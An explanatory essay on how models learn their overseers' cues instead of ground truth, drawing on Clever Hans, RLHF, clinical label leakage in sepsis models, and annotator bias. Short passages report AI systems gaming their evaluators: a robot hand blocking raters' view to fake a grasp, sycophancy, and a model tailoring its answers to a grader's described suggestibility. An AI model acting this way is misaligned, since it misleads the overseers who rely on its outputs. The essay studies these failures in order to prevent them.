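# How models learn the overseer's cues instead of the ground truth, and how to prevent it

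## Why a learner can score well by predicting its overseer

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic. Its owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would ask a question, and the horse would tap out the answer with a forefoot. It knew when to stop by watching whoever asked the question, because that person made a tiny, involuntary movement when the taps reached the expected number. Machine-learning models can learn to do something similar. Experts often supply the answers that train a model and the scores that grade it, so a model can do well by predicting what the experts believe, whether or not they are right. The methods for preventing this come largely from psychology and medicine, where researchers have long tried to keep their own expectations from influencing their results.

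### Pfungst's experiments

In September 1904, a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, looked for deliberate signals to the horse Clever Hans and found none. That autumn, Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran controlled tests in which he varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether the horse could see the questioner (Pfungst, 1911, *Clever Hans*).

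Pfungst showed the horse numerals on cards that nobody else present could see, so that the questioner would not know the answer. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only the horse could know the sum. He mixed these trials with ordinary ones so that fatigue could not explain a run of poor results. He used blinders 15 centimetres square for the tests of vision.

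| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer and was in view | Correct when one condition was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 (answer unknown) |
| Finding a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 (answer unknown) |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 (answer unknown) |
| Tapping a number in large blinders | 89% of 56 | 6% of 35 (questioner out of view) |

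In another 11 trials with blinders, the horse strained to look round, and Pfungst could not tell whether it had seen the questioner. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* gives 6% as the success rate when von Osten did not know the answer, but in Pfungst's book that figure is for the trials with blinders. Pfungst summed up the tests of knowledge as 90 to 100% correct when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when he did not. Two of his small series were higher, at 2 of 10 for numbers the horse had to remember and 4 of 14 for calendar dates. The horse's keeper was standing by and happened to know those four dates, which explains the second result.

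Pfungst then worked out which movements the horse was following. A questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and the horse began to tap. When the count reached the number the questioner had in mind, his head jerked up slightly and the horse stopped. To confirm this, Pfungst deliberately made the movements at the wrong time. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until 20, the horse tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until 14, it tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. They are stronger evidence than the failures in the table because a horse can fail for many reasons, but here the movement and the arithmetic indicated different answers and the horse followed the movement.

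Nobody taught the horse this on purpose. Von Osten gave it bread or carrots for correct answers. According to Pfungst's probable reconstruction, the wooden pins, counting balls and spoken words changed from one lesson to the next, but the teacher always straightened up at the right count, and a horse that stopped at that moment got the carrot. As the lessons went better, the teacher probably grew less tense, and his movement shrank until spectators could not see it. A reporter for the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, who had spoken to Stumpf, guessed much of this before the tests began, writing that what the horse had learned "was something quite different" from what its master meant to teach.

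### How people's judgements train a model

In AI training, the overseer plays von Osten's part. The overseer is the person or model whose judgements train or grade the learner. The ground truth is the fact the learner should report, whatever anyone believes; 3 and 4 make 7 even if the questioner has miscounted. A cue is anything in the data or setting that reveals what the overseer believes or expects, such as the jerk of the head. Leakage occurs when a model's input contains information it should not have, such as the answer or an expert's opinion of it. Blinding a person or model means withholding information that could sway what they do or judge. Pfungst blinded the questioner by hiding the card, and the horse by covering the side of its face.

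Developers use human judgements in two main ways. One is to collect inputs, such as X-rays, ask experts to label each one, and adjust the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The other is to have the model produce answers and graders score them. The best-known method of this second kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides into three steps. First, people rate or compare samples of the model's output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high scores from the reward model.

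Training improves agreement with the overseer, and the ground truth affects it only as far as the overseer knows it. Casper and colleagues note that a reward model learns what people approve of, and that the trained model can exploit the difference between that and the ground truth. They cite an experiment with a simulated robotic hand whose raters saw only flat images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked the same to them as grasping it.

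### A thousand questions

Suppose an expert answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. Of the 100 errors, 60 are predictable from the question itself, perhaps because the expert underrates a certain disease in young patients. The other 40 are slips with no pattern. We can compare each of three learners with both the expert and the truth.

| Learner | Agrees with the expert | Is right |
|---|---|---|
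| Always reports the ground truth | 900 | 1,000 |
| Copies the 60 predictable errors and is otherwise truthful | 960 | 940 |
| Copies the expert perfectly | 1,000 | 900 |

The two columns rank the learners in opposite orders. A developer who has only the expert's labels sees only the agreement column, where the truthful learner ranks last. Any change during training that makes the learner reproduce more of the 60 errors raises its score. Testing on new questions will not expose the problem if the same expert labels them, because the expert will make the same predictable errors on them.

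The perfect copier could reach 1,000 only by reproducing the expert's 40 slips, which would require memorising the expert's answers to these particular questions. On new questions, the highest expected score for any learner is about 960.

A learner maximizes its expected agreement with the expert on a question by giving the answer *a* for which P(expert says *a* | question) is largest. Outside the 60 predictable errors, the expert is right on 900 of 940 questions, or about 96%. The other 40 are slips that nothing in the question predicts, so the learner does best by giving the true answer to all 940. On the 60 predictable errors, the expert's most likely answer is wrong, and the learner gains by giving it. Copying an error can raise the learner's score even if the expert doesn't always make it. If an expert gives the same wrong answer to some type of question seven times in ten, a learner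 that copies it agrees seven times, while a truthful learner agrees at most three times.

Learning to predict people can also make a model better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on transcripts of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in the data. They attribute this to low-temperature sampling, in which the model chooses its most probable move nearly every time. Players blunder in different ways, so the move most of them would make tends to be better than what any one of them would play. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that the experts' errors must be uncorrelated for this to work, because if most players misjudge a position in the same way, the most probable move will be their shared mistake.

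Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support this. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learning to add long numbers still performed well with up to 80% of its training data randomly corrupted. Labels that a model had generated for itself, whose errors were biased, did more harm than random labels of similar accuracy. *SIMIT* (2026), which studies models that train themselves on images and text, states more generally that noise unrelated to the input does not change the best solution, even at substantial rates, but noise that falls on the model's existing mistakes reinforces them.

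An expert's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a learner will take from the labels. Two experts can each be right 90% of the time and still teach a learner very different things, if one makes scattered mistakes and the other consistently mislabels the same kind of case. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student model inherits the parts of its supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the best supervisor for one student may not be the best for another. This suggests that whether errors are predictable depends on the learner, and that a more capable model could find a pattern in errors that a weaker one would treat as noise.

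### How much gets copied in practice

The arithmetic shows which way training pushes a model but not how far a real model goes, and there is good evidence that some stop well short of fully copying their overseer. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned only from the labels of one at the level of GPT-2, yet recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Theorists have offered several explanations: the student may have more capacity than the teacher, or stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions), or its developers may stop training before it has absorbed all the teacher's errors.

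Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that whether a model learns the truth or its overseer's mistakes depends largely on which is simpler. Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first. If the truth explains the labels more simply than the overseer's mistakes do, the model may learn the truth and answer correctly where the overseer was wrong. But some mistakes are simple too. "Agree with the user" is a short rule, and if graders like agreement, it explains many of their scores. A model that learns this rule is sycophantic. Sycophancy is a special case of reward-seeking, in which a model conditions its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards.

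Harris and colleagues tested this on one-digit sums. A model had to say whether a user's answer was correct, under a scoring rule that sometimes gave more points for accepting a wrong answer than for rejecting it. The model accepted 47.4% of wrong answers before training and 47.9% after. They then trained it with a note in each prompt on how suggestible the grader was, and at test time described a grader who was not suggestible at all. The rate fell to 21.6%, though the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. The experiment is small and artificial, but the drop suggests that in the successful runs the model could tell right sums from wrong ones, and that its reports depended on the grader described. Harris and colleagues connect this to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents rather than what a human judge would conclude.

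### Inherited errors and missing signal

A learner that follows its overseer can do harm in two ways, which need different remedies. First, it inherits the overseer's errors, as the learner with 940 right answers does. Pfungst knew of one clear case from the newspapers involving the horse Hans. Hans gave the wrong day of the week, and when a bystander objected, von Osten agreed that it was Friday, not Thursday. When he asked again, Hans answered correctly.

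The other harm appears when the overseer has no opinion, because a learner that relied on predicting that opinion has no signal left. Hans's accuracy on numerals fell from 98% to 8% when the questioner could not see the card. Better labels would not have helped. Even with a questioner who never made mistakes, the horse would have done just as badly on the first question the questioner could not answer. An auditor who tests only in the presence of people who know the answers may never see this failure.

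In AI, the problem of learners predicting their overseers matters most on work that people cannot check well. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of code whose judges cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Whether it runs is the ground truth, but the judges' scores do not capture this. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising models on work that overseers cannot reliably judge unaided. These methods are needed even if models are not deceptive. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when people's judgement of a task is systematically flawed, their approval does not show that an answer is correct, and that training on approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which human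 evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors even in summaries of short texts.

A few cases in which the learner corrects its overseer are weak evidence that neither harm is present. Such cases seemed convincing in Berlin, where nothing did more for the horse's reputation, but Pfungst could find records of only seven among a very large number of trials. In one of them, Pfungst himself asked for 16 less 9, wrongly expecting 5, and the horse tapped 7. He attributed the cases he could explain to two mistakes that cancelled out: the questioner had the wrong number in mind and also moved at the wrong moment. Stronger evidence would be how often a learner is right when its overseer is wrong, measured over a set of questions chosen in advance.

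A cue can also be accurate. Suppose a model's input includes the expert's opinion, and the expert is right 90% of the time. A model that only repeats the opinion will also score 90%, even when every label matches the ground truth. The score is correct, but the expert learns nothing from the model. This is a particular risk with records that people create as they work. For example, the inputs to the Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system, included treatments that doctors order when they already suspect sepsis. Judging such a model requires measuring what it adds to the overseer's existing knowledge, which accuracy alone does not show.

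### Where the older evidence applies

Psychologists and medical researchers have studied these problems under separate names, and each literature applies to a different part of AI training. Research on expectancy effects, which are changes in a subject's behaviour caused by what the experimenter expects, applies to cues in the task. The head movement is the classic example. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a modern one, in which an AI research agent puts the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, where the model being tested can read it.

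Researchers have studied labelling errors among outcome assessors, the people who decide what result each participant in a trial had. Graders and labellers play a similar role in AI. What an assessor knows or hopes can produce observer bias, a systematic error in the assessment, and a learner can raise its score by copying a systematic error. Helping the graders does not necessarily remove this bias. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors even under scalable oversight protocols, which are meant to help people check models more capable than themselves.

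Unblinding happens when a subject recovers, by accident or inference, information that blinding was meant to hide. It happened in Pfungst's tests of the horse Hans. Before Pfungst could use large blinders, von Osten would agree only to a small pair that stood out at an angle from the horse's head. In 108 trials with these, Hans was right 24% of the time when he certainly could not see the questioner and 82% when he could. In 39 trials nobody could tell whether he had peered round the edge, and in those he was right 72% of the time. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as blind, which made it seem that Hans answered about half the questions correctly without seeing anyone. In December 1904 a Berlin newspaper then reported that Hans could still answer with blinders on.

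## Find where experts' judgements enter records and labels

Experts' judgements often enter a dataset without anyone recording them as opinions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give an example from hospital blood tests. Patients with an abnormal white blood cell count are more likely to be alive three years later than patients with a normal count taken at an unusual hour. A doctor who orders a blood count in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient. The record has no field for that worry, but a model can infer it from the time of the test, much as the horse Hans got his answers from the questioner's head movements. An auditor therefore has to check every field for traces of experts' judgements.

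### Four questions for every field

For each input and each label, the auditor asks who produced it, what that person knew, when it entered the record, and whether it will exist when someone needs the model's prediction. The table shows the answers for one field, for a model meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before they suspect it. The timing comes from *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), which studied patients at the University of Michigan's hospital.

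| Field | Who produced it? | What did they know? | When did it enter the record? | Will it exist when someone needs the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) | The treating doctor | The symptoms and results so far, which had probably made the doctor suspect an infection | A median of 46 minutes before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | Usually not, because a doctor who suspects nothing has little reason to order one |

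After filling in this row, the developer can either drop the field or keep it and use the model only for patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.

The last answer depends on what the model is for, so the developer has to fix the moment of prediction first. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, recommend doing this before choosing any variables, then tracing each variable's origin with clinicians and the people who run the record system. They advise relying on the time the system stored a value, because other timestamps can mislead. For example, staff at American hospitals flag some diagnoses as "present on admission", but they add the flag after coding the diagnosis, so it doesn't show that they knew of the diagnosis on the first day. Ramadan and colleagues also want published papers to state briefly where each class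 of variable came from and when it became available.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues make a distinction that helps establish who produced a field and what they knew. They call data clinician-initiated if it exists because of a clinician's decision. Examples are diagnoses, prescriptions, referrals and tests that are not routine for that kind of patient. Routine orders and direct measurements of the body are not clinician-initiated. One blood test can therefore contain both kinds of data, because the order records the doctor's decision and the result describes the patient.

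Sorting fields in this way can still leave staff's judgements in the measurements. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that suspicion also leads staff to measure things. If nurses check a patient's blood pressure more often because they are worried, the number of readings will reflect their worry even after a developer deletes every order.

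Medical researchers already ask some of these questions. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients* describes PROBAST+AI, a checklist for studies of prediction models. Reviewers use it to check whether each predictor was available at the intended time and whether people assessed it without inappropriate knowledge of the outcome.

Labels need the same audit as inputs. Many sepsis studies use a definition called Sepsis-3, which requires both organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, counted an infection as suspected only if staff had ordered a culture of a body fluid and given antibiotics. They acknowledge that this leaves out any case of sepsis that nobody treated. Those patients are labelled as not having sepsis.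 If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in a certain kind of patient, the labels are wrong in a predictable way, and a model raises its score by overlooking the same patients.

In two public datasets for autism screening, a formula calculates the label from questionnaire answers, and developers give their models the same answers as inputs. According to *Label leakage unmasked*, such a model only reconstructs the formula.

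### Leakage and borrowed judgement

Yang and colleagues separate two problems that can look alike in a model's score. In temporal leakage, the model receives information that nobody could have had at the time of the prediction. In the second problem, the model relies on judgements that clinicians had already made, such as a doctor's decision to order a test. The timestamps are in order, because the doctor ordered the test before the model made its prediction. Whether this reliance is a fault depends on the model's purpose. A model meant to warn doctors before they suspect anything should not have their judgement as an input, but it may be appropriate for a model that helps them after they have begun to investigate.

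Diagnosis codes are a clear case of temporal leakage, because hospital staff finalise them for billing after the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All three models scored about 0.97, better than published models that used much more of the record. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, palliative care and brain death, a code that staff can enter only once the outcome is known.

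The database's documentation warns against using the codes this way, but Ramadan and colleagues found that 37 of 92 published studies did so when predicting events within the same admission. They looked only at studies that used MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

A developer can remove this kind of leakage by freezing the data, which means giving the model only what a user could have seen at the moment of prediction. Other leaks are unrelated to time. In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) compare an information leak to accidental unblinding in a clinical trial. In one example, researchers collect mostly ill patients from one source and mostly healthy ones from another, then number them in that order. A model can learn that low numbers mean illness.

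Even when data are cut off before an outcome, they can still contain experts' predictions of it. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict from clinical notes whether patients would go home the day after spinal surgery. For patients who did, they kept only notes from the day of the operation. These notes still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow", and the model relied heavily on them. They then masked the most influential of these words in the training notes and retrained the model. Its probabilities became more accurate, but it was not consistently better at ranking patients, and it recognised fewer of those who went home the next day. The researchers could not tell how much of the masked language leaked the outcome and how much reflected sensible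 planning. They also note that a model may guess a masked word from the words around it.

Auditors should therefore search text for phrases as well as for the labels themselves. *Note2Narr*, which describes a system that turns counsellors' brief notes on students into longer narratives, reports both searches. The search for label codes found none, but the search for phrases found diagnostic wording such as "diagnosed with" in the records of 47 of the 224 students.

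### Predicting outcomes from hospital bills

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how much a model could predict from doctors' actions without seeing any results. They used billing data, which lists what hospitals did, from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The first day's charges on one heart attack patient's bill included a heart tracing, a chest X-ray, aspirin, heparin and two tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The bill contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

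They trained one set of models on demographic data alone, a second on that data plus details available at admission, and a third on all of this plus the first day's charges. The third set reached AUROCs of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a stay of a week or more, and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. The best published models using full electronic records had scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

The billing models came within 0.06 of the full-record models with much less information. The full-record models had 24 hours of data on each patient, including notes and laboratory results, while the billing models had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. The charges could reflect how ill a patient was only through what the hospital had chosen to do. The full-record models may therefore get much of their score from the hospital's choices too. If so, they have learned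 what clinicians already suspected and give them little new information.

The experiment shows that a model could do nearly as well by following clinicians, but not that the full-record models did. Doctors' orders depend on the patient's condition, so one model could use the orders and another the results, and both could reach similar scores. The models without charges also captured most of the signal already, so part of the 0.89 must come from facts such as the patient's age. The differences of 0.04 to 0.06 are only a rough guide, because the full-record models used different patients and their developers had tuned them to two particular hospitals.

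The figures are most useful as a minimum standard. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model should beat them before anyone claims it can guide decisions about individual patients. A developer in another field could set a similar standard by training a model only on the traces of experts' actions.

They also describe how a model that has learned from experts' judgements could mislead those same experts. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition, and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model still rates the patient as high risk because the test was ordered. The doctor may then do more tests to find out why, and those tests change the data the model depends on.

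### The time-cut test

Kamran and colleagues removed experts' actions from the evaluation more directly. They studied the first version of the sepsis model that Epic, a maker of hospital record software, had supplied to hundreds of American hospitals. At Michigan, the model scored each patient from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis.

For each hospital stay, the researchers chose a cut-off time and discarded all later scores. They kept the highest remaining score, since an alert goes off the first time a score crosses the threshold. They then calculated the AUROC across all stays and repeated the process with earlier cut-offs. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors order when they suspect sepsis.

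| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the criteria or the first sign of treatment, whichever came first | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 has little clinical meaning, because it includes scores from after the patients developed sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported it as the model correctly identifying high-risk patients 87% of the time, but AUROC does not measure that. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 79% of cases. The AUROC of 0.62 is not a fair test of early warning either, because in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of the tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Without the scores that followed those orders, the model did no better than guessing.

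The AUROC fell to 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues cut only at the first blood culture, but stayed at 0.61 when they cut only at the first order for fluids. They suggest that doctors may order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would make the culture an especially informative cue.

Some of the fall occurs because an earlier cut-off leaves the model with less data. Patients with sepsis had a median of 79 orders recorded when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The larger fall suggests that the Epic model did rely on doctors' suspicions, but much of the loss also occurred in the model without data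 on their orders. The difference between the two falls does not measure how much judgement contributed because, as Yang and colleagues warn, moving the cut-off also changes the patients and time spans being compared.

Epic replied by citing results on the wards. A spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations, which had studied the same model with different workflows, reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in their use. This does not contradict the Michigan result, since an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion might still speed up treatment. But the evidence for the benefit is not strong. The 44% matches a before-and-after study that Dutta, McMurry and colleagues consider prone to bias (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). The before-and-after study identified sepsis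 from billing codes, and staff who pay more attention to sepsis may record milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. Kamran and colleagues cite another evaluation in which the model did not speed up antibiotics at all.

### How the second version did

In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients, and it has done much better on the time-cut test. Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems and found AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 using scores from before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. The AUROCs were 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 before patients met the criteria, and it also did worse than the second version before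 doctors' orders.

Doctors in that study could see the new model's scores. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help classify the patient as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the model's accuracy, although sepsis was about as common after the new version arrived as before.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They ran a locally trained copy of the second version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals and repeated Kamran's test. Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they counted only scores from before the first blood culture or the first intravenous antibiotic, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. That drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that there was no significant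 degradation before doctors recognised sepsis. With the same lactate cut-off, a separate measure of the model's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the cut-off changed the mix of patients, so lost cues may not explain the whole drop.

How researchers count predictions can matter even more than the cut-off. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 stays in the Tufts Medicine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. It fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals sometimes do to reduce the burden on staff.

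Tuttle and colleagues explain that the per-patient method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, but the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. It therefore ignores earlier false alarms in patients with sepsis. However, the result at Tufts is lower than others. Among studies that counted individual predictions, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours.

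*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* reports that after one health system made Epic's model visible to clinicians, 1.21% of inpatients died, compared with the 1.82% expected from a model trained on earlier patients. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals could explain the difference.

The second version seems to give some warning before doctors act, but with many false alarms. In the study by Wong and colleagues, at a threshold that caught 60% of cases, 13 to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. But moving the cut-off in the time-cut test changes only the inputs. Who counts as a case under Sepsis-3 still depends on a doctor having ordered a culture and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient who has sepsis but is never treated, that alert counts as a false alarm in the study.

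### When a model may borrow an expert's judgement

Developers should always remove temporal leakage, because the leaked information will be missing whenever anyone uses the model. Borrowed judgement may well be available then, and removing it can discard some of the best evidence in the record. Lasko and colleagues point out that human experts use it too. For example, a radiologist looks at the film but also wants to know who ordered it and why. They see no reason a model shouldn't use the same information if it can infer it.

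Yang and colleagues accept this for a model that sorts patients by risk after doctors have begun to investigate, provided its developers tested it at that stage and in hospitals with similar practices. They object to using the resulting score as evidence that the model can warn doctors who have noticed nothing, and to assuming that the score will hold in a hospital that works differently. A hospital where staff are slow to recognise a disease or short of resources will order fewer of the tests the model relies on, and may also be the hospital that most needs help. A cue's meaning can also change. According to Lasko and colleagues, a powerful model can learn what it means when a certain doctor orders a test or when a test takes place at a weekend. There is little reason to expect either pattern to hold in another hospital.

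The remedy for a model that relies on experts' judgements is to test it under the conditions in which people will use it. If it is meant to help before experts form an opinion, the developer chooses in advance an observable sign that they have formed one, such as a note, a test order or a treatment. The developer then evaluates only the predictions made before that sign, and repeats the evaluation with other plausible signs. None of these signs shows exactly when an expert first became suspicious. A doctor may be uneasy for hours before writing anything down, and some lactate tests are ordered as routine screening, without any suspicion.

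A developer who claims that a model recognised a problem before the experts did needs stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues propose asking independent reviewers whether the patient was departing from the expected recovery, based on the record as it stood at a given time, such as 6 a.m. on the third day after an operation. The reviewers would not know what happened later, since hindsight could affect their judgement. The developer could then check whether the model's warning came after the problem was recognisable but before the doctors responded. Yang and colleagues report no trial of this procedure. It would take a lot of expert time, although they suggest manually reviewing only a sample.

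Experts' judgements can also be useful for comparison. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest training one model on doctors' actions and another on direct evidence such as scans. If a doctor's actions after a lung scan imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the doctor has missed something or the model has misread the image, and someone should review the case. This works only if the developer has kept the two sources apart, which is another reason to record where every field came from.

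### Models that learn the annotator

The people who produce training data for language models leave a different kind of cue. They often write the examples as well as the answers, and their habits of wording can give an answer away. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) was an early and clear test of whether models learn such habits. It used three datasets written by paid online workers, known as annotators. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA contain multiple-choice questions, and a few annotators wrote most of both datasets. In MNLI, the annotator sees one sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and the model has to identify which.

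Geva and colleagues gave BERT, a language model from 2018, the annotator's identity along with each example. They then removed the identity and tested the model on annotators whose examples were not in its training data. For each dataset, they held out five groups of five annotators and compared the model's accuracy on each group's examples with its accuracy on a random test set of the same size.

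| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity | Change on unseen annotators, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the model was given the annotator's identity, even though knowing who wrote a question should not help anyone answer it. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough that it could be due to chance. A model rarely receives the annotator's identity in practice, so Geva and colleagues also tested whether BERT could recover it from the text. They measured how well it recognised the five most productive annotators in each dataset using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result.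 BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA, 0.8 for the annotator who wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 on MNLI.

Geva and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell on unseen annotators only because those people wrote harder questions. For each of the most productive annotators, they held out all of that person's examples, then moved 10, 20 or 30% of them into the training set while keeping its size the same. If the questions were simply hard, a few examples should make little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, so unfamiliarity with the writer had been lowering the model's accuracy. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. Geva and colleagues suggest that the model depended less on any one annotator there because MNLI is large and its annotators shared the work more evenly.

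These experiments are about how annotators write and do not show that the model learned what annotators believe. They also used one fairly small model, so the size of the effect may be different in current systems. The same kind of recognition occurs in medical data. According to Lasko and colleagues, a model can easily infer which hospital a record came from and use this in its predictions, and site-specific patterns can influence a model even when its only input is the pixels of an X-ray.

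### Split the data by expert

In a random split, the same experts contribute to both the training set and the test set. A model that has learned their habits then scores higher on the test because of them. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for the two sets, and the same rule makes sense for anyone who writes, selects or grades examples. Each expert's work should go entirely into one set. If two experts worked on the same example, all of their work has to go into the same set.

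Developers can follow this rule only if they store an anonymous identifier for every expert who handled an example. They should hold out several experts at a time, because some experts' examples are harder than others'. BERT scored 7.7 points higher with one productive CommonsenseQA annotator held out than on a random split. That result alone would have suggested that new annotators posed no problem. Developers should also repeat the split with different groups. On CommonsenseQA, scores for a single group of five annotators had a standard deviation of 7 to 11 points across training runs.

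The same precaution applies to patients and hospitals. The developers of CheXNet, a model that reads chest X-rays, first split their data by image, so pictures of one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They corrected this, but Lasko and colleagues report that the model still failed to generalize to other hospitals. To learn how a model will do with new experts at a new hospital, a developer has to hold out both experts and hospitals from training.

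If the model is less accurate on examples from experts it wasn't trained on than on a random split, and adding a few of those experts' examples to the training data restores its accuracy, it has learned something particular to the experts it was trained on. If accuracy is the same, the model may still be copying errors that both groups of experts make. Finding those errors requires labels that don't depend on the experts' opinions, such as what later happened to the patient.

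## Stop people who know the answer from signalling it

People who know an answer can give it away while asking the question, so an expert's opinion can reach a model even if it appears nowhere in the records. The people who questioned the horse Clever Hans gave answers away by moving their heads. In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal showed that experimenters also signal the answers they expect. He gave them false expectations and checked whether their results changed to match.

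### How an expectation reaches the subject

*On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (Rosenthal, 1963) describes three experiments in which subjects rated people in photographs from −10 (extreme failure) to +10 (extreme success). The researchers had chosen faces that most people would rate as neutral. They told one group of experimenters to expect an average of about +5 and another group to expect −5. Both groups read the same instructions aloud. Across the three experiments, 30 experimenters tested about 375 subjects. In each experiment, every experimenter who expected high ratings got a higher average than every experimenter who expected low ones.

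One explanation was that experimenters rewarded the answers they expected, perhaps with a nod. If so, the bias should have grown during the session, but it was present on the first photograph and, if anything, shrank afterwards. Rosenthal concluded that the bias probably arose at the start, when the experimenter greeted the subject and read the instructions. His colleague K. L. Fode put some experimenters behind screens and had others stay silent. Tone of voice was probably enough to convey the expectation, but visual cues mattered more. Blocking the subject's view of the experimenter accounted for about 80% of the variation in the size of the bias.

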